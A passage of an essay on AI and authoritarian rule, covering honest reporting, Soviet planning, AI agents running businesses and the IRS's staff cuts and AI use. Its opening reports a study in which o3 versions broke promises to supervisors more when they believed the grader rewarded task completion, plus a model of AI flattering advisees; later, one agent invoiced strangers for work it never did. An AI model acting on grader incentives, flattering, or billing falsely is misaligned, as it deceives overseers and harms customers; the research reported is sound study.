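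Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate them. They took an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run that included no safety training, and trained two copies of each on invented documents. One set implied that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty, and the other implied the reverse. They then gave each copy a coding task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to its supervisor.

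| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader seemed to reward finishing | Broke it when the grader seemed to reward honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Further training had made the model's honesty depend much more on what it had learned about the grader. The researchers also tested gpt-oss-120b, a smaller OpenAI model, on questions of coding style. A version trained to cheat on tests shifted its behaviour towards the grader's supposed preference by 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version.

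The late version of o3 resembles the officials of 1958, whose figures depended on what they thought their superiors would reward. The comparison has limits, because companies give the models they release safety training, and the trend in o3 was stronger on some tests than on others. But the ruler could easily end up grading reports by how they made him feel. If his technicians adjusted the system every time a gloomy report annoyed him, they would be training it to send cheerful ones. This could happen even on the assumption that his machines obey, because a system can carry out every order and still wrongly report that the orders worked.

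*Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) uses a mathematical model to study flattery. The AI in the model has more information than the person it advises, and its objective includes both accuracy and that person's apparent satisfaction, so it slants its advice towards what he would like to believe. A naive user mistakes the slant for information, and even a sophisticated user, who can discount the predictable part of it, learns less than he would from honest advice.

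Suppose the true harvest could be 150, 200 or 250 million tonnes. If the AI always adds 50, the ruler can subtract 50 to get the true figure. If it instead reports 240, 250 and 260 respectively, only 20 million tonnes separate a disaster from a bumper crop, and an ordinary measuring error could hide that difference. Egorov and Sonin describe such messages as less responsive to reality. They also find that the distortion does most harm when a person's political preferences conflict with his prior beliefs. If that applies to rulers too, it would most harm a ruler who badly wants a policy to succeed but suspects that it is failing.

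### How a ruler could check his own AI

The easiest useful way to check a grain report is to weigh some grain. If yields differ from field to field by about half the average, measuring 2,500 randomly chosen fields would give the national average to within about 2%. A survey ten times less precise would still have shown that the reported harvest of 375 million tonnes was far too high. Robots could cut and weigh the crop. The ruler would have to keep the survey separate from the AI it was checking, and not interfere when the results contradicted him. China had a statistical service before 1958, so the difficulty was mainly political.

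The ruler could also ask several AI systems the same question. The political scientist Minxin Pei has argued that the Chinese Communist Party similarly keeps several rival security agencies so that it never depends on one. But AI systems that learned from the same censored text, or from graders with the same preferences, would probably make the same mistakes, so their agreement would prove little. A foreign system might make different mistakes, but the ruler would have to let a foreign company's software read his government's records and trust what it told him.

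The two studies of flattery suggest a more direct test. The ruler's engineers could train one copy of his AI to believe he hoped for a large harvest and another to believe he hoped for a small one, then give both the same data. Any difference between their answers would measure the flattery. Højmark and colleagues changed the models' beliefs through training because a capable model may recognise a preference stated in its instructions as a test. To repeat this, the ruler would need engineers able to retrain the system that runs his state, and he would have to trust them not to change anything else. This would give them a great deal of power over him, even though AI was supposed to let him rule with almost no help.

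He would learn little from any of these checks about what people think. Farrell notes that authoritarian governments try to find out through secret opinion polls and petition systems, which work only as far as people believe that an honest answer is safe. He would learn more from a freer press, but his opponents would read it too. A fairly honest election is more informative still, and in the model by Gehlbach and colleagues it can make a ruler safer on average, but he can also lose it. In 1988 Augusto Pinochet, the military ruler of Chile, asked voters for another eight years as president. They refused, and he left office in 1990.

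## Soviet planning and the management of an economy by computer

A ruler with accurate reports of how much coal and steel the country has must still decide how much of each to make and who should get it. In most countries, buyers and sellers settle this through prices. In the Soviet Union, planners made most of these decisions from the late 1920s until 1991, so the Soviet record is the best evidence of what running an economy by command involves.

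### How Soviet planners balanced supplies and uses

Gosplan, the state planning committee, drew up a "material balance" for each important good, a table of its planned sources (production, imports, stocks) and uses (other industries, households, exports, the army). If the uses exceeded the supply, planners changed the figures until the two matched.

This is difficult because industries use one another's products. In a hypothetical economy that makes only steel and coal, making a tonne of steel takes a tonne of coal, and mining a tonne of coal takes 0.1 tonnes of steel for rails and pit machinery. Everyone outside the two industries needs 80 million tonnes of steel and 100 million tonnes of coal.

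| Million tonnes | Steel | Coal |
|---|---|---|
| Production | 100 | 200 |
| Used by steelworks | 0 | 100 |
| Used by mines | 20 | 0 |
| Left for everyone else | 80 | 100 |

Now the leaders want 9 million more tonnes of steel for tanks. Steel output has to rise by more than that, because making the extra steel takes 9 million more tonnes of coal, and the mines need another 0.9 million tonnes of steel to dig it. That steel also takes coal to make. The corrections shrink with each round, and the plan balances at 110 million tonnes of steel and 210 million of coal.

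A clerk could do this for two goods in a few minutes. Gosplan kept roughly 2,000 balances, and other agencies and ministries kept tens of thousands more. For decades they did this mostly by hand. A change to the steel balance affected hundreds of other goods, so planners often stopped after a round or two of corrections and closed the remaining gaps by telling factories to manage with less. *Optimizing things in the USSR* calls the manual calculations "kind of a trainwreck" and mentions a researcher who complained that he spent 90% of his time cleaning data.

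Even tens of thousands of balances left out most of the detail. The economist Alec Nove put the number of distinct Soviet products in 1983 at 12 million, counting each size of brown shoe separately (Cosma Shalizi, *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*, 2012). If the planners covered 50,000 categories, each contained 240 products on average, and someone at the factory usually chose which to make.

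Factories tended to choose whatever met the target most easily. In 1959 Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev complained that they made chandeliers as heavy as possible because the plan measured output in tonnes. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2014), a review of Francis Spufford's novel *Red Plenty*, points out that a manager judged by numbers does better with ten million defective products than with 9,999,999 excellent ones. But it presents allocation as the larger problem, since even a good factory can't produce much without the right materials.

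Managers protected themselves by hoarding. They asked for more materials and workers than they needed, hid spare capacity to keep next year's target low, and kept stocks of anything they could swap with another factory. Hoarding made sense for each manager but made shortages worse, which gave everyone more reason to hoard.

The Soviet Union industrialised quickly, built more tanks than Germany during the war and put the first person into space. Central planning can work fairly well when leaders have a few goals and put them ahead of everything else. A ruler who mainly wanted weapons and power stations might find that good enough, even though his people would often have to queue for consumer goods such as shoes.

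### The calculation debate

In 1920 the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises asked how a socialist government would decide whether to build a railway. The railway would save some labour and fuel but use steel and engineers' time. A private company can compare these because each has a price. If the state owns every mine and steelworks, nobody trades steel, so it has no market price. The government then can't tell whether the railway is worth building.

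The Polish economist Oskar Lange replied in 1936 that a planning board could find prices by trial and error. The board would announce a price for coal, and the managers of state firms would decide how much to produce or use at that price. If firms wanted 210 million tonnes and the mines offered 200 million, the board would raise the price. The board would only need to know which goods were running short.

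Friedrich Hayek objected in 1945 that much of the knowledge an economy depends on never reaches a central board. A shipping agent knows that a particular vessel is about to sail half empty, and a foreman knows how to keep an old machine going. They may not be able to write this knowledge down, and it may be out of date by the time it reaches the capital. Prices let people respond to events they know nothing about. If a tin mine fails, the price of tin rises and buyers use less of it.

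The Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich had meanwhile found a way to calculate good plans. In 1939 he helped a plywood trust divide work among its machines. His method became part of what is now linear programming, which finds the best plan when inputs and outputs rise in proportion.

Suppose a bed needs one frame and one mattress. In a day, workshop A can make 80 frames or 40 mattresses, and workshop B can make 50 of either. If each workshop spends half the day on each product, they make 65 frames but only 45 mattresses, enough for 45 beds. In the best plan, B makes only mattresses, while A spends three-quarters of the day on frames and the rest on mattresses. Together they then make 60 of each, enough for a third more beds.

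The calculation also produces "shadow prices", which measure how much an extra unit of something would help. Workshop A gives up two frames for every mattress it makes, so the planners should value a mattress at two frames. This partly answers Mises, because planners can work out something like the prices a market would have given them. Hayek's objection remains, because somebody still has to know that A can make 80 frames and report it truthfully.

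### How long a full plan would take to compute

Shalizi estimated how long it would take to plan a whole economy by linear programming. The best methods with a guaranteed running time need a number of steps proportional to (*m* + *n*)^1.5 × *n*² × log(1/*ε*), where *n* is the number of quantities to choose, *m* the number of constraints and *ε* the error the planners accept. If *m* grows in proportion to *n*, a problem a thousand times larger takes about 30 billion times as long.

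He assumed, generously, that a desktop computer could solve a problem with 12 million quantities in one second. That would cover every product in Nove's count, but a plan has to treat the same product in different places as separate goods, because a winter coat in Smolensk is no use to someone in Moscow. With a thousand locations there are 12 billion quantities, and the computer would need about a thousand years.

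This obstacle has become much smaller. The largest supercomputers now perform more than 10^18 operations a second, very roughly ten million times as many as a good desktop in 2012. The software can't use all that speed, but if it could, the thousand years would shrink to about an hour. The methods have also improved. Shalizi's formula describes the worst case, but most real products use only a small fraction of the others as inputs. Newer solvers take advantage of this by using many steps that each need little computation and can be spread across many graphics chips. A planner who accepts a rough answer can also stop early.

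A more detailed plan can easily use up the extra speed. If each product needs a million combinations of place and date, the formula gives a running time of about three million years even on the supercomputer. Fixed costs also make the best plan harder to find. A flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk needs a crew and a lot of fuel even if it carries nobody, and no general method can quickly find the best plan when many costs are like this. But airlines manage with schedules that are good but not optimal, and a ruler could do the same, since he would only have to do better than Gosplan.

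Even with faster computers, a planner also has to decide what to aim for. A program can maximise output only after someone has decided how many towels are worth one coat. Shalizi argues that dictatorship doesn't solve this, because a dictator is one person and can't have real preferences about millions of goods. Whoever fills in the details for him decides who gets what. Planners could use AI to estimate what people want from their past purchases, but they would have to keep correcting the estimates, and the easiest way is to see what people buy when they have a choice. That requires shops, money and prices that can change.

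Shalizi thought planning was possible in principle. In a follow-up, *The Impossible Takes a Little Longer* (2012), he stressed that it works with good data, a clear goal and a problem of limited scope, and that larger problems become manageable as computing power grows.

### Whether AI could collect local knowledge

AI might also weaken Hayek's objection. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue that AI can turn much local knowledge into data that a headquarters can use. A shopkeeper once knew better than any executive which customer liked peppermint ice cream, but Walmart can now learn such things from till records. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies was already using a computer system to tell its shops when to mix dough and hand out free samples.

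In their model, a headquarters works with several local managers, each of whom has some equipment and the knowledge that makes it useful. If the knowledge can't move, the managers should own the equipment, because they then have more reason to learn about their area. If AI can transfer it, central ownership is better when the gains from coordination are large enough. With *N* branches, of which headquarters can keep track of only *K*, it is certainly better if

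*λ* > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + *α*(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)).

Here *λ* is how many times more valuable a manager's extra effort is when headquarters coordinates the branches, and *α* is the share of its value that the manager could get by working alone. Suppose there are 1,000 branches and *α* is 0.2. If headquarters can keep track of 100 branches, coordination has to make effort about twelve times as valuable. If AI lets it keep track of all 1,000, a factor of just over 1.2 is enough.

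The economist Daron Acemoglu (2023) recalls Hayek's remark that the knowledge he meant "cannot enter into statistics". The ice cream example shows that some of it now can. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect people to keep a shrinking advantage in rare situations with little data. But people also have to be willing to share what they know, and a foreman has a good reason not to if he expects AI to replace him afterwards.

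Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, replies that AI could also move knowledge away from the centre. A restaurant owner with AI could forecast demand as well as a chain does, and so have no need to join one. He also questions whether a model of firms can support conclusions about command economies. Walmart is a poor guide to planning a whole economy because it plans inside a market. It knows what a lorry driver costs because other firms want to hire him, it can aim simply for profit, and its customers can shop elsewhere if they dislike its choices. A ruler who planned the whole economy would have none of these advantages.

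### AI agents running real businesses

Running one business in a market is a much smaller job than planning an economy, and researchers have begun to test whether AI can do it. In December 2026 the AI safety company Andon Labs released *Make Me a Million-Bench*, a trial in which AI agents choose a business idea and try to make a profit. Faisal (2026) describes the design in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*. Three models each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece, and all 15 businesses lost money. Every business had a bank account, a debit card, web hosting and email, and its AI could create more agents to share the work. The rules banned unsolicited sales messages and required delivery within 24 hours.

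| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 1 | $128 | $256 |

Astra had the smallest losses because it was the least active. It spent only $65 per business on advertising and turned away paying customers because it read the delivery rule too literally. Fable sold funeral programmes and energy reports for builders, but spent more on advertising than it earned. The losses don't include the cost of running the models. But few human founders make a profit in their first 77 hours, and Andon Labs concluded that the models were getting close.

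Models do much better in simulation. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, GPT-6 Astra finished a simulated year of running a vending machine business with an average of $15,515. In August 2025, none of the company's agents running real vending machines had made a meaningful profit, even with regular human help, according to its *Safety Report August 2025*. By the end of that year, the best models could run one at a profit, as technews (2026) reports in *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由*.

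Shops and cafés have proved harder. In April 2026 Andon Labs put an agent called Mona, built on Google's Gemini, in charge of a Stockholm café with human baristas. Mona arranged the electricity, permits and suppliers, but bought 3,000 rubber gloves and forgot what it had already ordered (Landymore, 2026, *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*). It also ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove (Willison, 2026, *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*). In November the café still had fewer than ten purchases on most days (Tuutti, 2026, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*).

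The eggs are a small example of the local knowledge Hayek described, because the baristas knew there was no stove. But one line in Mona's notes would have fixed the problem, and better models will probably retain more information.

Setting the right goal may be harder. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven models each received $300, a computer and an instruction to make as much money as possible. After 72 hours, none had any revenue, and one had invoiced strangers $12,431 for work it had not done. Like the heavy chandeliers, the invoices matched the instruction but were useful to no one.

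If AI learns to run businesses well, a ruler could have thousands of capable managers who use local information and market prices. This would look more like Hayek's economy than Gosplan's and give the ruler less reason to plan everything himself.

### A ruler who leaves markets alone

Most modern dictators leave markets largely alone. A ruler who did this would avoid most of the problems of planning, but he would still need to provide money that keeps its value, courts that settle disputes, and a believable promise not to seize what people build.

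Courts would probably be the easiest, at least for ordinary cases. The ruler has no stake in a quarrel between a baker and a miller over a delivery of flour, so AI judges could settle it quickly and fairly. Keeping money sound is harder because the ruler gains by printing more of it, as Mobutu did. The promise is hardest because it restricts only him.

In 1993 the economist Mancur Olson explained why a ruler without legal limits might still limit what he takes. A roving bandit takes everything he finds and moves on, so people stop producing much worth stealing. A stationary bandit settles in one place and keeps other bandits out. He expects to be there next year, so he does better by taking a regular share and leaving people a reason to work. He may also build roads, because his share is worth more when people produce more.

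Suppose people would produce 100 a year without tax, and 1 less for every percentage point of tax. A tax of 20% or 80% would raise 16, while a tax of 50% would raise 25, the most any rate can raise, so the bandit should charge 50%. He could instead seize all the firms and savings at once, which would bring him 250 but end investment for good. The tax would bring in 500 over 20 years but only 125 over five, so he should leave the firms alone if he expects to rule for 20 years and seize them if he expects to last only five.

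An obedient machine army would give a ruler more reason for restraint if it led him to expect a longer rule. But investors would have to guess how long he expected to rule, and a cancer diagnosis could change that expectation. He might also want things other than revenue. Mobutu seized foreign businesses in 1973 and stayed in power for more than 23 years afterward, so the prospect of a long rule evidently did not restrain him.

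According to Olson's argument, the ruler has a motive to keep his promise, but nobody can hold him to it. A firm that breaks a contract can lose in court, but a ruler faces no such penalty if nobody can sue him, vote him out or overthrow him. His promises therefore become harder to believe as his control becomes more complete, even if he means them.

English kings had this trouble. In 1672 Charles II suspended repayment of about £1.3 million, most of it owed to London bankers. After the revolution of 1688 Parliament gained control over taxes and borrowing, and within nine years the government's debt rose from about £1 million to nearly £17 million. The economists Douglass North and Barry Weingast argued in 1989 that people lent more because Parliament could now make the Crown repay them. Some historians point out that interest rates stayed high for decades afterwards.

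China is an awkward example for this view, because private firms there invested heavily for decades although no court could overrule the Communist Party. Many officials had careers, and sometimes family money, that depended on growth, which probably gave investors some protection. A ruler who replaced his officials with machines would remove that protection along with them. If he had enough oil income, he could worry less about losing investors.

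### Whether AI could make the promise binding

The ruler could try to build the promise into his machines. He would program police robots to reject orders to confiscate a factory, and the central bank's software to reject orders to print money beyond a limit. Nobody could bribe or frighten the machines, so if this worked, it might protect property better than most constitutions do. But the machines would then no longer obey all his orders, so he would have to give up part of the coercive control that made him secure.

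He would also have to convince people that the restriction was real. Outsiders would need to inspect the software, confirm that the machines were running it, and rule out any hidden way to change it. Anyone able to update the system could remove the restriction, but if nobody could update it, its mistakes would remain. He could share the right to make changes with a foreign government or a council of investors, but he would then depend on people who could refuse him.

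Even a real restriction might have gaps. The ruler could leave a factory's ownership untouched but tax it at 95%, withdraw its safety permit or cut off its electricity. People who write contracts can't list every such trick in advance, and his AI would be good at finding the ones they missed.

A more modest arrangement hardly needs AI. The ruler could deposit money in a foreign bank and let arbitrators in a neutral country pay investors from it if he seizes their property. Many governments already accept foreign arbitration to reassure investors. AI could speed up the process by monitoring for breaches. But the deposit would protect investors only up to its value, and it would do little for small local businesses, such as a bakery in a provincial town.

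### An economy whose workers are also AI

If the ruler owned all the factories and AI did all the work, he would not need private investors, and many of the Soviet Union's incentive problems would shrink or disappear. Machines don't need wages to work hard, and an AI that found a better way to cast steel could share it with every foundry the same day. The AI running a factory would have no career to protect by hiding spare capacity. The case for local ownership in Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model would also become much weaker, since AI managers wouldn't need a share of the profits to learn about their area.

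Training could bring some of these problems back. If engineers reward each factory's AI for the factory's own output, it may learn to hoard parts and make whatever is easiest to count. They could instead reward every system for the success of the whole economy, but then a foundry's AI would learn little from its reward about how well it had run the foundry.

The problems of knowledge would shrink less. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig point out that even an all-AI economy would need some local decisions, because signals take time to travel, connections fail and nobody can plan for every situation. The AI managers could spread the calculation among themselves by trading at prices they adjusted as they went, much as Lange proposed.

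The ruler would still have to decide what the economy was for. If he wanted only palaces and more robots, the planning might be fairly simple. But millions of people would presumably still live in his country, and they would have no wages. If he gave them money and let them choose what to buy, his machines would learn from their purchases what to make, but if he gave them rations, he would have to guess what they needed.

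A ruler planning an economy could get some help from foreign prices. Soviet-bloc governments based the prices in their trade with one another on world market prices, since their own prices were a poor measure of what goods were worth. A ruler who controlled the whole world would have no foreign prices to copy.

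## The US tax agency after its 2025 staff cuts

A ruler who leaves markets alone can rely on taxes for revenue, but someone has to collect them. In the United States, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) does most of this work. It collects about 96% of the federal government's funding, according to the agency's profile of its head, *Chief Executive Officer Frank J. Bisignano*. In 2025 the IRS lost more than a quarter of its staff while its leaders promoted AI as a way to manage with fewer people. The effects are unusually well measured because several official watchdogs recorded what happened.

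### Who left

The IRS lost 31,273 employees, about 30% of its workforce, between January 2025 and January 2026, according to the *Snapshot Report* (2026) from its overseer, the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA). The IRS also hired about 2,000 people, so its workforce fell by 28% overall, to roughly 75,000.

Most of the departures were formally voluntary. More than 21,000 people accepted offers to resign and stay on full pay until at least the end of September 2025, though some of them had already received dismissal notices. The IRS therefore had limited control over which skills it lost. It lost about 33% of its revenue agents, who audit people and businesses, and about 32% of its tax examiners, who process and check returns. The IT department lost 29% of its staff, and transfers to other work brought its total reduction to 42%. The IRS also lost 40% of its employees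 aged 55 or older. It later invited 1,262 of those who had resigned to come back, and 422 had done so by January 2026.

### The effect on revenue

Taxgirl's *IRS Enforcement Revenue Fell To $93.8 Billion In 2025* (2026) details the revenue figures that TIGTA published in August 2026. US fiscal year 2025 ran from October 2024 through September 2025.

| | Fiscal 2023 | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
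| Revenue from audits | $7.1 billion | $10.0 billion | $6.5 billion |
| Revenue from pursuing known tax debts | $69.8 billion | $82.1 billion | $81.8 billion |
| All enforcement revenue | $86.1 billion | $98.7 billion | $93.8 billion |
| All taxes paid | $4.7 trillion | $5.1 trillion | $5.3 trillion |
| Audit and collection staff at year end | 20,098 | 27,217 | 19,612 |

Revenue from audits fell by $3.5 billion, or 35%, in fiscal 2025. The loss was only about 7 cents in every $100 of federal tax, and total tax payments rose by 4.2% the same year.

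The 35% figure probably overstates the effect of the cuts by then. Fiscal 2024 was an unusually good year because the IRS had just hired thousands of people with extra money from Congress. Audit revenue in fiscal 2025 was only about 8% lower than in fiscal 2023. The cuts also began about four months into the fiscal year, and an audit can take years to bring in money. The extra tax that auditors proposed, which should respond sooner, fell by 8% in fiscal 2025 after falling by 9% the year before.

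For the same reason, much of the damage may not have appeared yet. The division that audits small businesses and the self-employed started no new audits from March to September 2025 because it didn't know what staff it would have. Across the agency, new audits of individuals fell by 30%, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *IRS enforcement activity fell despite record tax collections, TIGTA says*. Kiplinger's *Fewer IRS Audits Doesn't Mean It's a Tax Cheat Free-For-All* reports that audits of people with incomes of $10 million or more fell by two-thirds in fiscal 2026, from 6,786 to 2,264. But the cuts can't explain every decline. New audits of partnerships fell from 6,709 in fiscal 2023 to 1,589 in fiscal 2025, and most of that drop came in fiscal 2024, while the agency was still growing.

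Treasury officials told Reuters that enforcement revenue rose 12% in the first five months of fiscal 2026, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Tax enforcement weakened after Trump job cuts, IRS data shows*. The agency's head, Frank Bisignano, gave senators the same figure in April. He said the five largest cases had brought in about $2 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *IRS CEO Promises Audits of Wealthy as Democrats Slam Worker Cuts* (2026). Most enforcement revenue comes from known debts, so it can rise for some time while audits decline.

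Scott Horsley concludes in NPR's *The IRS slashed its staff. One result?* (2026) that the lost audit revenue outweighs any savings on staff. That is probably true of fiscal 2025, when the IRS was still paying most of the people who had resigned. The savings will grow in later years, but the losses may grow faster if people who expect no audit start to cheat more. *Things Really Are Getting Worse at IRS* (Williamson and Chen, 2026) reports a projection by the Yale Budget Lab, a research centre, that the cuts will cost $600 billion over ten years. That is about $60 billion a year, or 17 times the fall in audit revenue. The projection depends on guesses about how taxpayers will behave, and it will be hard to check because the IRS has delayed its next estimate of unpaid tax.

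### The 2026 filing season

Americans file most of their tax returns between January and April. The agency required filing-season staff who resigned in 2025 to stay until that season ended, according to *2025 Tax Filing* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The 2026 season was therefore the first real test of the smaller workforce.

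Bisignano called the season "the most successful filing season in IRS history". Taxpayer Advocate Service's *National Taxpayer Advocate issues mid-year report to Congress* (2026) describes it as largely successful, with nearly 139 million individual returns processed and more than 90 million refunds issued. But the National Taxpayer Advocate, Erin Collins, who represents taxpayers from inside the agency, also said that people who needed help often struggled to get it, according to Bramwell (2026) in *Taxpayer Advocate Tells Congress About IRS Hits and Misses This Tax Season*. Chen (2026), at the Brookings Institution, a think tank, judged the results more harshly in *The Trump administration's IRS cuts undermined filing season performance*.

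| | 2025 season | 2026 season |
|---|---|---|
| Returns processed by the end of the season | About 98% | About 98% |
| Calls answered, of those sent to staff | 70% | 56% |
| Average wait on the phone | 8 minutes | 14 minutes |
| Average time to process a paper return | 16 days | 30 days |

Most returns are electronic, and software handles them with little human help. People with simple electronic returns noticed little, while those who filed on paper or had to prove their identity waited much longer. This difference explains how Bisignano could describe the season as good while Chen described it as bad. Staff had to process 17% more returns and letters by hand than the year before.

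Paper returns took longer to process partly because the IRS lacked staff to update its computer systems, according to GAO's *2026 Filing Season* (2026). To fill gaps, the agency reassigned about 1,200 human resources and IT specialists to answer calls and process returns, and hundreds of them failed their first certification exams. In late February it obtained special authority to hire 8,000 people quickly. Other delays had little to do with staffing. The government was phasing out paper cheques, so the agency held up millions of refunds to people who had not given bank details.

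### What the agency used AI for

In June 2025 the IRS had 126 active AI projects, up from 10 reported in August 2022, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The tax agency was still developing 77 of them.

| Purpose | Projects | In operation | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal efficiency | 59 | 14 | Summarising meetings, translating 60-year-old computer code |
| Tax compliance and fraud | 43 | 18 | Scoring returns for audit, spotting false claims |
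| Help for taxpayers | 24 | 17 | Chatbots, simpler letters |

In a typical compliance project, AI compares many returns and gives each a risk score. An official looks at the high scores and decides whether to open an audit, and an auditor then examines the taxpayer's records. These tools could make auditors more productive, but they aren't designed to replace them. One official told GAO that the agency might never use one model for ranking returns because there might be nobody to audit the returns the model picked.

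The cuts also weakened the agency's AI work. Its research unit lost 63 people who had worked on AI, and the chief technology officer's team paused or suspended its support for 10 of its 11 projects. Officials also expected a slower problem, because the models learn from the results of past audits. Fewer audits mean less training data, especially about new ways of cheating after a change in the law.

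Hardly anyone has measured whether the tools work. The agency's list of AI projects gave no expected benefit for more than a quarter of them. Taxpayers held nearly 25 million sessions with its chatbots and voice bots in the 2025 season, up from 5 million a year earlier, but that figure doesn't show how many sessions gave a correct answer. Cohn (2026), in *IRS chatbot results may be wrong*, warns that wrong answers could lead people to file incorrect returns. Bisignano has told lawmakers that technology helps the agency choose its audits better, which is plausible but hard to verify while so many audits are unfinished.

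Older automation has a better record. In 2024 the IRS resumed sending automatic letters about unpaid tax and missing returns, which it had paused during the pandemic. Revenue from collecting known debts rose by 17% between fiscal 2023 and 2025, largely because of these letters. The phone-based collection service brought in $14.1 billion with 2,857 employees in fiscal 2025, compared with $12.7 billion with 4,828 employees the year before. TIGTA warned against reading this as an 88% gain in productivity, because the year-end staff count left out many employees who had worked for part of the year.

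The agency has since expanded its use of AI. By September 2026 it had hundreds of AI uses, some without a risk assessment, according to *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* (Cohn, 2026). In November an IRS official described a trial of an AI agent that assembles evidence in possible fraud cases and leaves the decision to a person, according to *The IRS says an AI agent will “build a case”* (Contestability, 2026). *Tax chief pushes 'AI-first IRS' to get more out of agency's workforce* (Heckman, 2026) reports that Bisignano wants an "AI-first IRS", but that the agency also hired more than 4,000 people in 2026, which kept its headcount roughly level.

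The IRS record is therefore good evidence about hasty cuts, but it shows little about the limits of AI. After the cuts, the agency still had about as many people as in 2021, and TIGTA considers its headcount "consistent with historical staffing", according to Heckman (2026), in *IRS workforce issues prominent among watchdog's FY27 priorities*. The trouble came from losing so many experienced people so quickly, before the tools were ready. A fair test of AI would keep the experienced staff for a year or two, give auditors and AI the same randomly chosen returns, and compare what they found.

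AI might do very well in such a test. Suppose it took $10 of computing to check one return against every record the government holds. Checking 150 million returns would cost $1.5 billion a year. The IRS estimates that taxpayers under-reported $539 billion of tax for 2022, so AI would cover its costs by recovering 0.3% of that. The actual gain would depend on how much of the unreported income appears in any record.

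### Why most tax arrives without an audit

The IRS audits about one individual return in 500. All its enforcement brought in less than 2% of the tax paid in fiscal 2025, and taxpayers paid the rest without an official having to pursue them.

Most workers' employers withhold an estimate of the tax from each pay packet and send it to the government. After the end of the year, the employer reports the total to both the worker and the government, and the worker files a return and either receives a refund or pays the difference. Banks and brokers also report interest and dividends, usually without withholding any tax. IRS computers compare these reports with the returns and send a letter when the numbers don't match. This matching programme raised $3.9 billion in fiscal 2025, but its main value is that it deters people from lying on their returns.

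The IRS's estimates of how much income people fail to declare show how much this matters.

| Type of income | What the government receives from others | Share not declared |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | Full reports and withheld tax | 1% |
| Interest, dividends, pensions | Full reports | 6% |
| Partnership income, capital gains | Some reports | 15% |
| Small businesses, rents, farms | Few or no reports | 55% |

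A Danish experiment makes it unlikely that evasion varies by type of income mainly because the people who earn each type differ in honesty. The economist Henrik Kleven and colleagues took a sample of more than 40,000 taxpayers, and tax officials thoroughly audited a random half of them. Many of these people had both income that employers or banks had reported and income that only they had reported, and the audits found almost no evasion on the first kind and a great deal on the second.

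Fear of punishment doesn't fully explain why people pay tax, since they declare almost half of the income the state can hardly see. Suppose a plumber hides $1,000 and saves $300 in tax. If an auditor catches him, he pays the $300 plus a $300 fine. If the chance of being caught is one in 500, his expected cost is $1.20. The true chance is higher because the IRS picks suspicious returns, but it would have to reach 50% to make hiding the money unprofitable.

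In 1988 the political scientist Margaret Levi called this behaviour quasi-voluntary compliance, because people choose to pay but the state punishes those it catches not paying. Levi argued that people pay when they expect the ruler to deliver what he promised in return and expect others to pay their share. Punishment helps convince them that others will pay, and honest taxpayers feel cheated if they think everyone else is evading tax. A cut in audits could therefore gradually reduce payments even from people who have never been audited.

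### What one ruler would need to tax workers

Most of a tax agency's work is desk work, so an obedient AI could replace much of its staff, though inspecting a restaurant's kitchen or counting the cars in a dealer's yard would still take robots or people. But the agency's staff do only a small part of the work of collecting taxes. The IRS estimates that the average taxpayer spends about 13 hours on a return. For 150 million returns, that equals a year's work for about a million full-time employees, while the agency has 75,000. Employers and banks do additional work.

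| What the ruler needs | Who supplies it now | What AI could do |
|---|---|---|
| Bills, letters, desk audits | Tax officials | Nearly all of it |
| Tax deducted from wages | Employers | Deduct it, if wages pass through a system he controls |
| Accurate records of pay and sales | Employers, banks, shops | Compare records and flag suspicious ones |
| Facts nobody else records | Taxpayers | Estimate them from spending and travel |
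| Income to tax | Workers and firms | Replace them only by doing their work |

The ruler could collect much of this tax by force. About 20,000 American firms have 500 or more employees, and together they employ over half of all private-sector workers. Threatening 20,000 firms is much easier than threatening 100 million workers, and AI could monitor every payroll. Withholding also makes a tax strike difficult. The Indian peasants whom Gandhi hoped to enlist held their own crops and could refuse to pay, but an employee can't refuse to pay tax that his employer has already deducted. A ruler who inherited such a system could probably collect from large firms for years without anyone's goodwill.

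The ruler would have more trouble with small firms, where a boss and a worker can agree to cheat. Suppose a worker earns $1,000 a week and keeps $700 after tax. If the boss pays $850 in cash and reports nothing, each gains $150. A large company can't easily do this with thousands of employees, because any one of them could report it. If the ruler raised the tax to 50%, a secret deal at $750 would gain each of them $250, so more people would take the risk. He could ban cash and use AI to look for people who spend more than they declare. That would catch many of them, but some would trade in dollars or goods, and others would work less. Zaire's farmers responded to bad official prices by smuggling their coffee.

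Levi's two conditions would be harder to meet by force. AI could reassure people that their neighbours were paying, and might do it better than the IRS does now. But it couldn't assure them that the ruler would spend the money on roads and clinics instead of palaces, because an obedient system would fund whichever he chose. Taxpayers don't have to believe he has a right to rule (a separate problem, which East Germany's leaders faced), but they must think that paying is worthwhile or unavoidable. A ruler with enough oil, like the one in Equatorial Guinea, can do without most of their money. A ruler without oil or a fully automated economy would still depend on people he doesn't employ to earn the income he taxes, and to keep earning it where he could see it.

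## The United Arab Emirates and Albania: handing government work to AI

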